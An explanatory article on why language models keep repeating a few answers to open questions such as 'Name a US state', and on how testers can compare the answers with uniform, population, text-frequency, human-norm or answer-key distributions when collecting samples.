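# Repeated answers in language-model recall, and how to test them against the base rate of the items

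## What it means for a model to repeat a few answers

Many questions people ask language models have more than one acceptable answer, but the models often return the same few. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at its default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without a user's chat history. No single reply is wrong, since a fair draw from a list of the world's cities could land on Valparaíso, so the fault is visible only when the replies are compared. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found much the same narrowing across 105 models.

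To test for repeated answers, a researcher counts the model's answers, chooses a real distribution to compare them with, and calculates how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that ends the reply. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In a hypothetical example where "Val" has probability 0.8 as the first token and "paraíso" has probability 0.95 after it, the reply has a 0.76 probability of beginning with "Valparaíso".

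So for one prompt, one set of settings and no earlier conversation, each possible answer has a fixed probability. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this fact to avoid sampling. Ansari asked open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) for a random integer and, for each number, added up the probabilities of the usual ways of writing it. The sum included the probability of stopping after the number, because otherwise the total for "1" would also count every "17". Asked for an integer from 1 to 30, with its reply already started as "Answer: ", Google's small chat model gemma-3-4b-it gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Anyone who sampled that model a thousand times would expect 17 every time, or all but once.

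Temperature reshapes the token probabilities before the draw. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.99 and 0.01. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token. Temperature can have a large effect on real answers. For one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, Ansari found that the most likely number had a probability of 0.36 at temperature 1 and 0.58 at temperature 0.7. An answer distribution therefore depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, and a result reported without the settings is hard to interpret.

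Raising the temperature often can't stop a model from repeating a few answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between options in stated proportions. On some of these tasks, the most likely token was more than a million times as probable as the runner-up. A 70–30 split would then require a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that when the temperature is raised, much of the probability taken from the most likely tokens goes to a long tail of unsuitable tokens rather than to the rare valid ones.

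Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer is then its average probability over all the reasoning the model might have written, weighted by how likely each piece of reasoning is. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot switch off that model's reasoning and by default do not see its text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning is always on for GPT-6 Astra. With models like these, testers can estimate an answer's probability only by sampling repeatedly and counting the answers.

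### Closed sets, recall and base rates

A *closed set* is a list of possible answers that someone can write out in full, such as the fifty US states, the letters A to D, or the integers from 1 to 100. The cities of the world become a closed set only once the tester chooses a particular gazetteer. A full list lets the tester count the items that never came up as well as those that did.

In a *recall task*, the model must produce an item from what it learned in training, without seeing a document that contains it. "Name a US state" is a recall task, but asking "Which state does this letter come from?" with the letter attached is not.

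The *answer distribution* is the share of a model's answers that goes to each item. The *base rate* is each item's real share of the population the question is about. If the question is which state Americans live in, California's base rate is roughly 12% and Wyoming's is under 0.2%.

Much of the evidence on repeated answers comes from requests for random numbers, which only marginally fit these definitions because they need almost no recall. Researchers like them because the request itself determines the right distribution, in which every number should come up equally often. These requests show the narrowing very clearly, but they don't establish how a model will behave when the items are states or occupations and the real shares are uneven.

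### One question many times, or many questions

The same closed set can turn up in two quite different tasks.

A *one-prompt task* repeats a single question that has many valid answers, such as asking a model to "Name a US state" 500 times. Jang and colleagues ran several such tasks on GPT-4o, with 200 calls each. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. For integers from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to flip a coin, it answered heads in 85%.

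Each call has to be a fresh conversation. If the model can see its earlier answers, they influence the later ones, and the result can look better than it is. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked chat models for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a single reply. The overall counts were much more even than in separate calls, but the most common number of repeats within a list was zero, compared with three in truly random lists of that length. With fresh conversations and unchanged settings, the answers are independent draws from one distribution, like rolls of a die that may be loaded.

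A *many-question task* uses many different questions, each with its own right answer from a shared closed set. An example is "In which US state was this person born?", asked about 500 politicians. The model may put nearly all its probability on one state for one politician and spread it over many states for the next, so each answer comes from a different distribution. Unlike the one-prompt task, this task has an answer key. If a model answers "New York" whenever it fails to recall the right state, it will give that answer more often than the key does, and the extra ones will be errors. Comparing only the totals can miss errors. Suppose the right answer is Ohio for half the questions and Texas for the other half. A model that swapped the two every time would match the key's totals and get every question wrong.

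*PageRecall* (2026) contains a small measured case, although its system looks up scientific papers before answering and so isn't relying on recall. Over 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, with an accuracy of 84%. If that accuracy refers to the same 50 questions, only 8 answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 Ds were correct and the key leaned towards D. The paper instead treats the key as roughly even, which would make 22 nearly double the expected count. The system probably still overused D, because when the researchers moved the option texts between the letters and asked again, all six resulting corrections went in the direction they had predicted. Measuring the overuse would require the actual key.

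Researchers can also control the answer key in advance. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes rearranging a ten-option test so that the right answers were spread evenly across the letters A to J. With this balanced key, the researchers could see that models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often.

However, a task can have letters as answers without asking many different questions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models to write 1,000 medical exam questions each, one per call, and to place the correct option at random among A, B, C and D. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B placed it at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time. The letters form the same closed set as in *PageRecall*, but here each model receives one request a thousand times, and no letter is the right answer for any given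 call.

### Concentration is not the same as mismatch

A model's answers are concentrated when a few items make up most of them, and mismatched when the items' shares of the answers differ from their real shares. People easily confuse the two, partly because they coincide for random numbers, where the shares should be even and any concentration is therefore a mismatch.

A model that gives the same answer most of the time may still be matching the base rate. About nine people in ten are right-handed, so a model asked many times for the handedness of a randomly chosen person should answer "right" about 90% of the time. A model that split its answers evenly would say "left" five times too often, yet a measure of variety would rank it above the model with the correct frequencies.

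A third model might answer "right" every time, which omits left-handers and puts its frequencies off by ten points. But "right" is still the best guess about any one person. Always guessing "right" is correct 90% of the time, whereas guessing it at random nine times in ten is correct only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Whether the third model has done badly depends on whether the user wanted a good guess about one person or a set of answers that resembles the population. If the prompt doesn't specify which, the mismatch is hard to interpret.

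### Base models and post-training

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. First they train a network on a very large body of text, solely to predict the next token. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to follow requests. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce the kinds of reply that people rate highly.

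The narrowing is usually much stronger after post-training. The base version of the Google model that kept answering 17 gave that number a probability of about 3%, slightly less than an even share. West and Potts compared one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with four post-trained versions of it, collecting 1,500 integers from 0 to 10 from each. By their measure, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even distribution as the base model's, or more. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. Comparison with a base model helps show what post-training changed, but it cannot replace comparison with the base rate.

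### Where the concern came from, and who needs the test

Researchers began to discuss the problem widely after *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model leaned heavily towards 97. The post originally attributed this narrowing to RLHF, but its author later added a correction that OpenAI had apparently not used RLHF on that model. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, and that the narrowing was stronger in that model than in models trained with RLHF.

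Repeated answers matter most today to people who treat a model's replies as a sample. Some social scientists use models in place of survey respondents, describing a person in the prompt and asking the model to answer as that person would. Jang and colleagues paired descriptions of people with opinion questions and gave each of 100 pairings to GPT-4o 50 times. In 57% of the pairings, all 50 answers were identical. For those pairings, a researcher who treated the answers as 50 draws from a range of opinion would in effect have only one.

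Developers who generate synthetic data (artificial examples for training or testing other systems) face a similar problem, as the lopsided exam keys show. When they only need random numbers, they can work around it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can produce fairly random numbers if they run code or work through a random-number algorithm step by step. But the algorithm method failed for GPT-4o in tests by Jang and colleagues, because the starting number the model supplied was itself far from random.

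Auditors of bias need the test because a lopsided count is weak evidence unless they know what the count should have been. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write descriptions of people for an image generator. The prompt stated a target of 49.5% men and 50.5% women, based on US Census figures. GPT-4o described men 75% of the time, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout described women 97% of the time. Both models failed to follow a distribution they were given, so the results don't show what either would have produced from recall.

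## Choosing the distribution to compare with

When a prompt doesn't state a target distribution, the tester has to choose one, called the *reference distribution*. Different reference distributions suit different questions, and the same answers can match one but not another.

| Reference | Question a tester can settle with it | For the US states |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Does the model spread its answers over everything acceptable? | 2% for each state |
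| Real-world frequency | Do the answers resemble a particular population? | Each state's share of residents, births or patients |
| Frequency in text | Do the answers follow how often people write about each item? | Each state's share of mentions in a large body of web pages |
| Human answers | Does the model answer as a group of people would? | The share of people who name each state first |
| Distribution stated in the prompt | Can the model follow a numerical instruction? | Whatever shares the prompt gives |
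| Answer key | Does the model overuse some answers across many questions? | Each state's share of the right answers |

Real-world frequency is the base rate. A gap from the uniform reference, by contrast, doesn't show that the model is wrong about any population.

### The US states under three references

The prompt "Name a US state" has fifty valid answers, so the uniform reference gives each state 2%. The population reference is much less even. The shares of residents in the table below leave out the District of Columbia and come from the July 2025 estimates announced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026).

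In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how often each US state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of roughly 900 million web documents. They used it as a stand-in for the text that models learn from. New York came first and Washington third.

| State | Uniform share | Share of residents | Rank by residents | Rank by mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2% | 11.5% | 1 | 2 |
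| Texas | 2% | 9.3% | 2 | 4 |
| New York | 2% | 5.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Washington | 2% | 2.3% | 13 | 3 |
| Kansas | 2% | 0.9% | 34 | 18 |
| Wyoming | 2% | 0.17% | 50 | 47 |

Suppose one model names every state equally often and another names states in proportion to their population. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first model's distance is 0 from the uniform reference and 0.36 from the population reference, and the second model's distances are the reverse, so which model fits better depends on the reference.

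Zhang and colleagues found something similar with real answers. When they asked GPT-4.1 to list all the possible answers, every state came up equally often. They compared the results with each reference using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as one becomes a worse predictor of draws from the other. The list scored 0 against the uniform reference and 0.438 against the text counts. When they asked for a probability beside each state, those probabilities scored 0.352 against uniform and 0.132 against the text counts. So asking for probabilities is better if the goal is to follow the text rather than to spread the answers evenly.

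Very heavily concentrated answers fail the test against any of these references. Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024) found in *SimpleStrat* that GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on "California" when asked to name a US state. That is more than 43 times the even share and about 7.5 times the population share. It also exceeds California's share of state mentions in RedPajama, which must be less than half because California ranks second to New York. The choice of reference matters most for milder mismatches, such as when a state gets 5% or 10% of the answers.

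### Uniform over the valid items

Wong and colleagues built a benchmark, CoverageQA, around the uniform reference. They wanted questions with several equally likely right answers that anyone could check without extra context. They searched Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, for combinations of properties that a suitable number of items share, and had GPT-4 turn each combination into a question. For example, one question is to name a European country that uses the euro. The benchmark has 105 questions, with an average of 28.7 valid answers each.

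For open-weight models, they calculated the probability of every valid answer and measured the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. For closed models, they asked each question 100 times and recorded the fraction of valid answers that appeared. A model that sampled uniformly from 29 valid answers would produce about 97% of them in 100 tries on average, but with 50 valid answers it would produce only about 87%. A score below 100% can therefore be partly due to chance.

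CoverageQA is now mainly of historical interest because the models that Wong and colleagues tested are several generations old, but later researchers reused some of its questions. Zhang and colleagues took ten of them, wrote thirty more in the same style, and replaced the uniform reference distribution with counts from web text. This changed the test from one of even coverage to one of fidelity to web text.

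A uniform distribution is the right comparison when the user asks for a random choice from a list or needs answers that cover the range of options, as a developer does when generating varied test cases. But "California" is an acceptable answer for a user who sends "Name a US state" once. A tester who calls the answers biased because they aren't spread evenly across the states is adding a requirement the prompt doesn't include.

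An even distribution also depends on how the tester divides up the list. Wong and colleagues give the example of baby names. US records for 2015 contained 18,993 different names for girls and 13,959 for boys, so a model that chose evenly among names would pick a girl's name 58% of the time, while a user might reasonably want half and half. Similarly, if a list contains both "wine" and "white wine", the tester has to decide whether to count them as one item or two, which changes every other item's share.

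### The One-Word Census

The most extensive recent data on one-prompt tasks come from Parikh's One-Word Census. Its October 2026 version covers 105 models from more than twenty labs, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and uses 96 prompts. One prompt is "Pick a word", and the other 95 name a category, as in "Name a tree", with categories from cheeses to philosophers. All 96 tell the model to reply with one word only. Earlier versions had 44 models and 31 prompts, so figures quoted from them differ.

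Each model received each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation and at a requested temperature of 1. Parikh counted two answers as the same only when the words matched after routine cleaning, so the results don't depend on a second model's judgement of similarity. The runs produced 78,348 valid answers, or a little over 800 per category.

The most frequent answer in a set is the *modal answer*, and its share of all the answers is the *modal share*. In 28 of the 96 categories, the modal share was at least 80%. "Sahara" made up 99% of the deserts, "oak" 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. The median modal share was 58%. The most even category was virtues, where "honesty" made up 23% of the answers. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 372 of the 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity", although almost any English word would have been acceptable.

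These shares pool all the models, so they reflect both how often each model repeated itself and how often different models agreed. Both effects were strong. GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 different words on average across its eight answers to a prompt, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 1.4. When models didn't give the most common answer, they tended to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

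Weak or obscure models don't explain the result, because the 87 models from major US, Chinese and enterprise labs had an average modal share of 64%, compared with 56% for the other 18. Those 18 were mostly small open models and models tuned to play characters.

Parikh also compared each model with the pooled answers of all the others. An answer's score is the negative base-2 logarithm of its share of that pool, so an answer with half of the pool scores 1 bit and an answer with an eighth scores 3 bits. Parikh added one to each count so that an answer nobody else gave wouldn't get an infinite score. Model averages ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

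Comparing a model with other models is convenient because it requires no outside data, but it only shows how conventional the model is relative to the others. A high score isn't necessarily good. In a hand-checked sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid, and most of the other seven didn't belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

### Frequency in text

Because models learn by predicting text, one might compare their answers with how often each word appears in general English. For each category, Parikh took all the answers that any model had given and used a published lexicon of word frequencies to calculate how often each would come up if drawn in proportion to its frequency. The models' modal answer would have taken 12% of the draws on average, but its actual share averaged 63%.

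The models' favourite answer was the most common English word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Carrot" made up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers and "potato" was given only 4 times, although "potato" is about three times as common in English. "Serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in English among the 122 words that models picked. Still, more common words tended to get more answers within most categories, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order).

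So the models aren't sampling words at their general frequency, but their repeated answers could still come from training text. People mention potatoes in recipes, farming reports and restaurant menus without offering them as an example of a vegetable. Counting how often each word follows "a vegetable such as" would be a fairer test, and carrots might rank above potatoes in that count.

Words with several meanings can badly distort any text count. "Washington" is a state, a capital city, a president and part of a newspaper's name, which is probably why it ranks third in RedPajama but thirteenth by population. "Georgia" is also a country, and "New York" is also a city. Some names also appear inside others. A simple search for "Virginia" finds every mention of West Virginia, and a search that ignores capitals finds "Kansas" inside "Arkansas". A search for "Kansas" also finds Kansas City, most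 of which is in Missouri.

Parikh argues that words with extra meanings bias the census comparison in favour of the word-frequency explanation, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. But the bias is reversed when the extra meanings belong to a rival of the modal answer, as they would for "bass" or "sole" among fish, because they raise the rival's predicted share and lower the modal answer's. The 12% figure is therefore approximate, though correcting it probably wouldn't close a gap of fifty points.

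A tester can correct a text count by reading a sample of the matches. If 40 of 100 randomly chosen mentions of "Washington" refer to the state, the tester multiplies the count for "Washington" by 0.4, then corrects each other name by its own fraction before calculating shares. The harder problem is that developers of closed models don't publish their training text. Counts from a public collection show what people write on the web, and the tester can only assume that they match the text a particular model was trained on.

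### What people say when asked the same thing

Psychologists have long asked people to list members of categories such as birds or tools. The resulting tables, called *category norms*, record how many people named each item and often how many named it first. First answers are the closest human equivalent to a model's one-word reply.

Parikh compared the census with American norms that James Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004, which share 20 categories with it. On average, the most common first answer in a category made up 36% of people's answers, while the models' most common answer made up 69% of theirs. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. "Oak" was the first answer of 31% of people, against 95% for models. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of people, but it made up 3 of 828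 model answers.

The two exceptions were occupations, by one percentage point, and countries. Two-thirds of the people named their own country, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The human answers reflect where the participants lived, so they are a poor basis for concluding that models underuse the United States. A group of Norwegian students would presumably have given different answers.

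The comparison has other weaknesses, several of which Parikh points out. People listed as many items as they could, while models gave one. The shared categories lean towards those with an obvious favourite, since the models' average of 69% in them is well above the median of 58% for the full set. Wording also affects the answers, as models said "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to "Name a gemstone" but 88% of the time with the norms' phrase, "a precious stone". Parikh therefore reran the six categories with mismatched wording on 44 models, using the norms' phrases.

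Each person also contributed only one first answer per category, while each model contributed up to eight. To make the samples more comparable, Parikh gave each model one vote per category, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. This widened the gap, with the leading answer taking 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The *effective number of answers*, which is the number of equally frequent answers that would be as concentrated as the observed ones, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Almost all the models' votes (92%) went to answers that some person had also given, so the models were mostly using a small part of the human range.

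Even so, this compares many models with many people. Asking one model the same question 500 times instead tests whether one model can stand in for many people, which is the right test for simulated surveys. It doesn't show that the model is more repetitive than a person, because nobody in these norms answered the same question 500 times.

#### Old and local norms

The 2004 norms came from American undergraduates, and answers change with place and time. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, collected British answers and compared them with the American ones. The rank correlation between how often the two groups named each item was only 0.35. The groups agreed well on colours and units of time, but not on trees, vehicles and weather. Cider, which 45% of the British participants named as an alcoholic drink, is missing from the American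 list.

Differences over time can be just as large. Banks and Connell note that the dances Americans named most often were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, and ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop by 2004. In Britain, 45% of recent participants named the hoodie as an item of clothing, which nobody had done in 1983.

Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, help to show which categories are safe to compare with norms from another period or country. They compared lists from 1,011 Australian adults aged 18 to 85 with Australian norms from the 1980s and with Banks and Connell's British norms. Precious stones differed little, with correlations above 0.9 in both comparisons. Clothing had changed most since the 1980s (a correlation of 0.49), and birds differed most from the British norms (0.43).

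Even these correlations overstate how well the norms agree, because Zheng and colleagues calculated them only for items on both lists. The blue tit, the second most common bird in the British norms, isn't on the Australian list, so it didn't affect the result. When Banks and Connell compared their own norms with the American ones, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.72 after they dropped the items that only one country had named.

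Banks and Connell had only 20 participants per category, while the American researchers had at least 600, so their norms are newer but less precise. With 20 participants, a single person moves an item's share by five percentage points. For an answer that 36% of people give, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way with 600 people and about 21 points with 20. However, the American tables leave out any item that fewer than 5% of participants named, so a tester who treats missing items as zeros will count a model's rarer answers as errors.

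If the comparison matters, the best human reference is a new sample of people from the relevant country who each answer the model's exact prompt once.

### Real-world frequency, stated targets and answer keys

A real-world reference needs a population and a way of counting it. For the question "In which state was this person born?", the reference should count births rather than residents, because many people who live in Florida or Arizona moved there. If a model writes case histories for a disease, its patients should match the people who have that disease, who may differ greatly from the general public in age, sex and ethnicity. Comparing them with the national census could make an accurate model look biased.

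For some populations, using an old table makes little difference. No state's share of US residents changed by as much as half a percentage point between 2020 and 2025, so last year's figures would give the same result as current ones for almost any set of answers. This stability is a clear advantage over category norms, in which even the most common answer can change.

A table of base rates, however accurate, is the right comparison only if the prompt calls for those rates. "Name a US state" doesn't mention residents, so it doesn't call for state populations. If the prompt is "Choose a US resident at random and name the state they live in", the answers should follow state populations, and a model that gives each state 2% is wrong.

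Zhao and colleagues stated the distribution of men and women in the prompt. Doing so removes most of this uncertainty, but the test then no longer involves recall. A model could follow the stated proportions even if it could not have supplied them itself.

For a task with many questions, the tester should compare the model's answers with the distribution of correct answers in the answer key, counting only the questions the model answered. If a model declines 100 of 500 questions, and the correct answer to most of those 100 is Texas, the model will seem to answer "Texas" too rarely compared with the full key, even if every answer it gave was correct.

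### Prompts that ask for the favourite

Some prompts, such as "Name a typical tree", look like requests for a sample but have a single best answer. If oak is the most typical tree, a model should answer "oak" every time, and 500 such answers will fail a comparison with any spread-out distribution even though each one is correct. Phrases like "the most likely", "your best guess" and "an average American" have the same effect.

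People's first answers aren't a reliable guide to what is typical, either. Banks and Connell had a separate group rate how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 to 5. Higher-rated items tended to be first answers more often, but the relationship was only moderate. A tester who wants to know whether a model picks typical examples therefore needs ratings like these rather than a table of frequencies.

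Asking for an unusual fruit doesn't produce a spread of answers either. When Parikh asked 44 models to name one, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but mostly two common answers had replaced one.

Human answers also depend on whether the question asks for a favourite or a random choice. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number between 1 and 100 and another for their favourite number in that range. The favourites averaged 30.7 and the "random" numbers 46.9, and neither set was truly random. Numbers such as 7, 13 and 42 were popular favourites, while 5, 67 and 69 tied as the most common "random" choices.

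A model's answers to a request for a random number can be compared with an even spread, with the numbers people pick when asked to choose at random, or with people's favourite numbers. GPT-4o returns 42 so often that its answers are far from all three, though 42 looks more like a common favourite than a common random pick. Someone who compared the answers with the wrong set of human data might conclude that the model was imitating how people choose at random.

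The plain prompt "Name a tree" could be a request for any tree or for a good example of one. A tester who wants a sample should say so in the prompt.

### Fixing the reference in advance

With this many candidates, anyone who looks at the answers first can usually find a reference that makes the model look bad and another that makes it look good. The safest rule is to choose the reference, and write down the reason for it, before collecting any answers. In practice that means four steps:

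1. Complete the sentence "These answers should match the distribution of ... because ...". If the second half is hard to write, the test isn't ready.
2. Check that the prompt asks for that distribution. If someone who saw only the prompt couldn't tell, reword it.
3. Take the list of valid items from an outside source, not from the model's answers, and settle the awkward cases, such as whether the District of Columbia counts as a state. Save the table of shares with its source and date.
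4. If two references are defensible, name both now, say what a gap from each would mean, and report both results.

A tester who can't complete the first step can still report how concentrated the answers are, without calling them mismatched. A tester who finds a better reference after collecting the answers can use it but should label the result exploratory. Parikh used that label for an analysis of trends in a different part of the census, after deciding to drop some Claude models from it once the data had been collected.

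## Collecting and cleaning the answers

After choosing a reference distribution, the tester collects the answers. Small choices at this stage can change an item's share by more than fifty percentage points, so the tester should make them before the first call to the model and write them down.

### Write several wordings

Two phrases with nearly the same meaning can produce very different answers. In Parikh's census, diamond made up 30% of the answers to "a gemstone" and 88% of the answers to "a precious stone". The other gemstone answers were mostly sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%). Only 44 of the 105 models answered the "precious stone" prompt, but this doesn't explain the gap, because when 41 of those 44 answered the "gemstone" prompt in July 2026, their most common answer was sapphire.

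A mismatch that appears under only one wording of the prompt may be due to that wording. A tester should therefore write perhaps three to five wordings, run each the same number of times, and report the results for each as well as the total.

The wordings must all ask for the same thing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, such as love and travel. Among replies that a labelling model could classify, the most common idea for a topic made up 48% with the plain request and about 35% with the strongest rewordings, such as one telling the model to avoid whatever most models would write. Those rewordings changed the task, so replies to them should be counted separately from replies to the plain request.

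If the prompt lists the options, their order also affects the answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes a test in which a model had to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire". The model favoured "up", but when the list began with "up, down", it favoured "left" and "right". Shuffling the options for every call keeps the same item from always benefiting from its position.

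The required answer format can also change the result. Parikh's prompts told models to reply with one word, which makes answers easy to count. To check whether this limit caused the narrowing, Parikh repeated the prompts without it and counted the first definite answer in each reply. Oak made up 94% of the trees with the limit and 95% without it, while rose went from 93% of the flowers to 85%. But the most common painter changed from Picasso, with 59% under the limit, to Vincent van Gogh without it, probably because "Van Gogh" is two words.

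A one-word limit would be a poor choice for US states, since ten of the fifty have two-word names. The instruction "Reply with the state's name only" keeps replies short without discouraging answers like "New York".

### Start a fresh conversation for each call

Each call should start a new conversation and go through the developer's API rather than a chat app, which may add its own instructions or details from the user's earlier chats.

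*Illusion* tested how seeing earlier answers affects a model by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits from 0 to 9. When each prompt included all the previous answers, the totals were fairly even, but the model tended to avoid the digits it had just given. When each prompt included only the last answer, the model tended to alternate between high and low digits. The answers weren't independent in either case, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

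The same rule applies to tasks with many questions. If a model has just answered "Texas" for one politician, that answer shouldn't be in the context when it answers for the next.

### Fix and record the settings

**Model version and date.** A product name can cover several versions, so the tester should record the exact identifier sent with each call. Collecting all the answers within a few days also helps. When Schaeffer and colleagues retested their 15 models to check a small change of wording, the providers had withdrawn two of them. Models that remain available may be fairly stable. Parikh found that the answers of 41 models changed no more between July and early autumn than they would through resampling alone, although the most common insect answer switched from ant to butterfly.

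**Host.** Different companies can serve the same open-weight model, sometimes in compressed form. Parikh ran Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a local computer with its weights compressed to 8 bits. This version's answers were much less conventional than the hosted version's, and the two had the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories.

**Temperature.** A model may not use the temperature a tester requests. Parikh reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each call to a company hosting the model, and repeated the census at temperature 0. Only 58 of the 105 routes showed a clear drop in variety. The other 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. The setting may have worked on some of those 47, because if a model already gives almost the same answer every time, lowering the temperature can't reduce the variety much. A tester can check by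 running a prompt that usually gets varied answers 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed (*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, 2025). Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15% between runs. When they ran one of the models on their own hardware without any speed optimisations, the results were identical every time. They suspect the variation comes from the methods hosts use to serve many users quickly, such as processing several requests together.

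A model's answers can vary between runs, which matters for tasks with many questions if each question is asked only once. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on 50% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 98% and 94%. A second run of the same 500 questions could therefore give noticeably different totals for a small model, and a few repeats will show how much they vary.

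**Reasoning.** The census's score in bits, which Parikh calls *surprisal*, is lower when a model's answers match those of other models. Users can switch reasoning on or off in 25 of the models. These averaged 1.54 bits at the default setting and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, which means a typical answer matched about 34% of the other models' answers by default and about 23% with reasoning off. The answers of 22 of the 25 models were more conventional at the default setting than with reasoning off.

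Reasoning doesn't always narrow the answers, though. In the *Illusion* tests, switching it off made the Qwen3 models' bias worse, and they returned only 42 when asked for a uniform draw from 1 to 100. This is possibly because the prompt specifies a target distribution, so a model can reason about how to meet it, whereas "Name a tree" specifies none. A tester who wants to know what users receive should keep the default reasoning setting, and can run a second set with reasoning off to measure its effect. The limit on reply length also needs to be high, because some census calls failed when a model used it up on reasoning.

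**Tools.** A model with web search can look up answers instead of recalling them, and a model that can run code can call a random-number generator. Testers should turn both tools off unless they want to study the complete product.

### Single calls, lists and token probabilities

There are three common ways to draw the answers, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
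|---|---|---|
| Many calls, one answer each | How likely each answer is when a user asks once | Chance error, which shrinks as calls are added |
| One call for a list | Which items the model can name, and in what order | Each item depends on the ones before it |
| Reading token probabilities | How likely each answer is, without chance error | Many models don't reveal them, and reasoning makes them misleading |

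The items in a list aren't independent draws, because the model generates each one with the earlier items in its context and usually avoids repeating them. Asking for a list therefore removes the concentration that the tester wants to measure. When asked for one state, GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on California. If such a model lists ten different states, California can make up only 10% of the list, and if it lists all fifty, each state makes up 2%.

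In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) compared lists with single answers, using Meta's first Llama models and a version tuned to follow instructions. They asked for random numbers and for sentences drawn from a small made-up grammar. Lists were generally further from the target than single answers. In one list from the tuned model, most sentences after the fifth contained "and", which wasn't in the grammar. The researchers cautioned that lists might do better with other settings.

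Newer results are mixed. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gives models 448 sampling tasks, normally with 100 separate calls for each. Asking for lists of 10 or 35 values instead helped some models and hurt others, and models failed on longer lists. *Illusion* found that lists often had the wrong number of values and repeated in cycles. Keeping only the first value from each list doesn't solve the problem, because those values didn't match the target distribution either.

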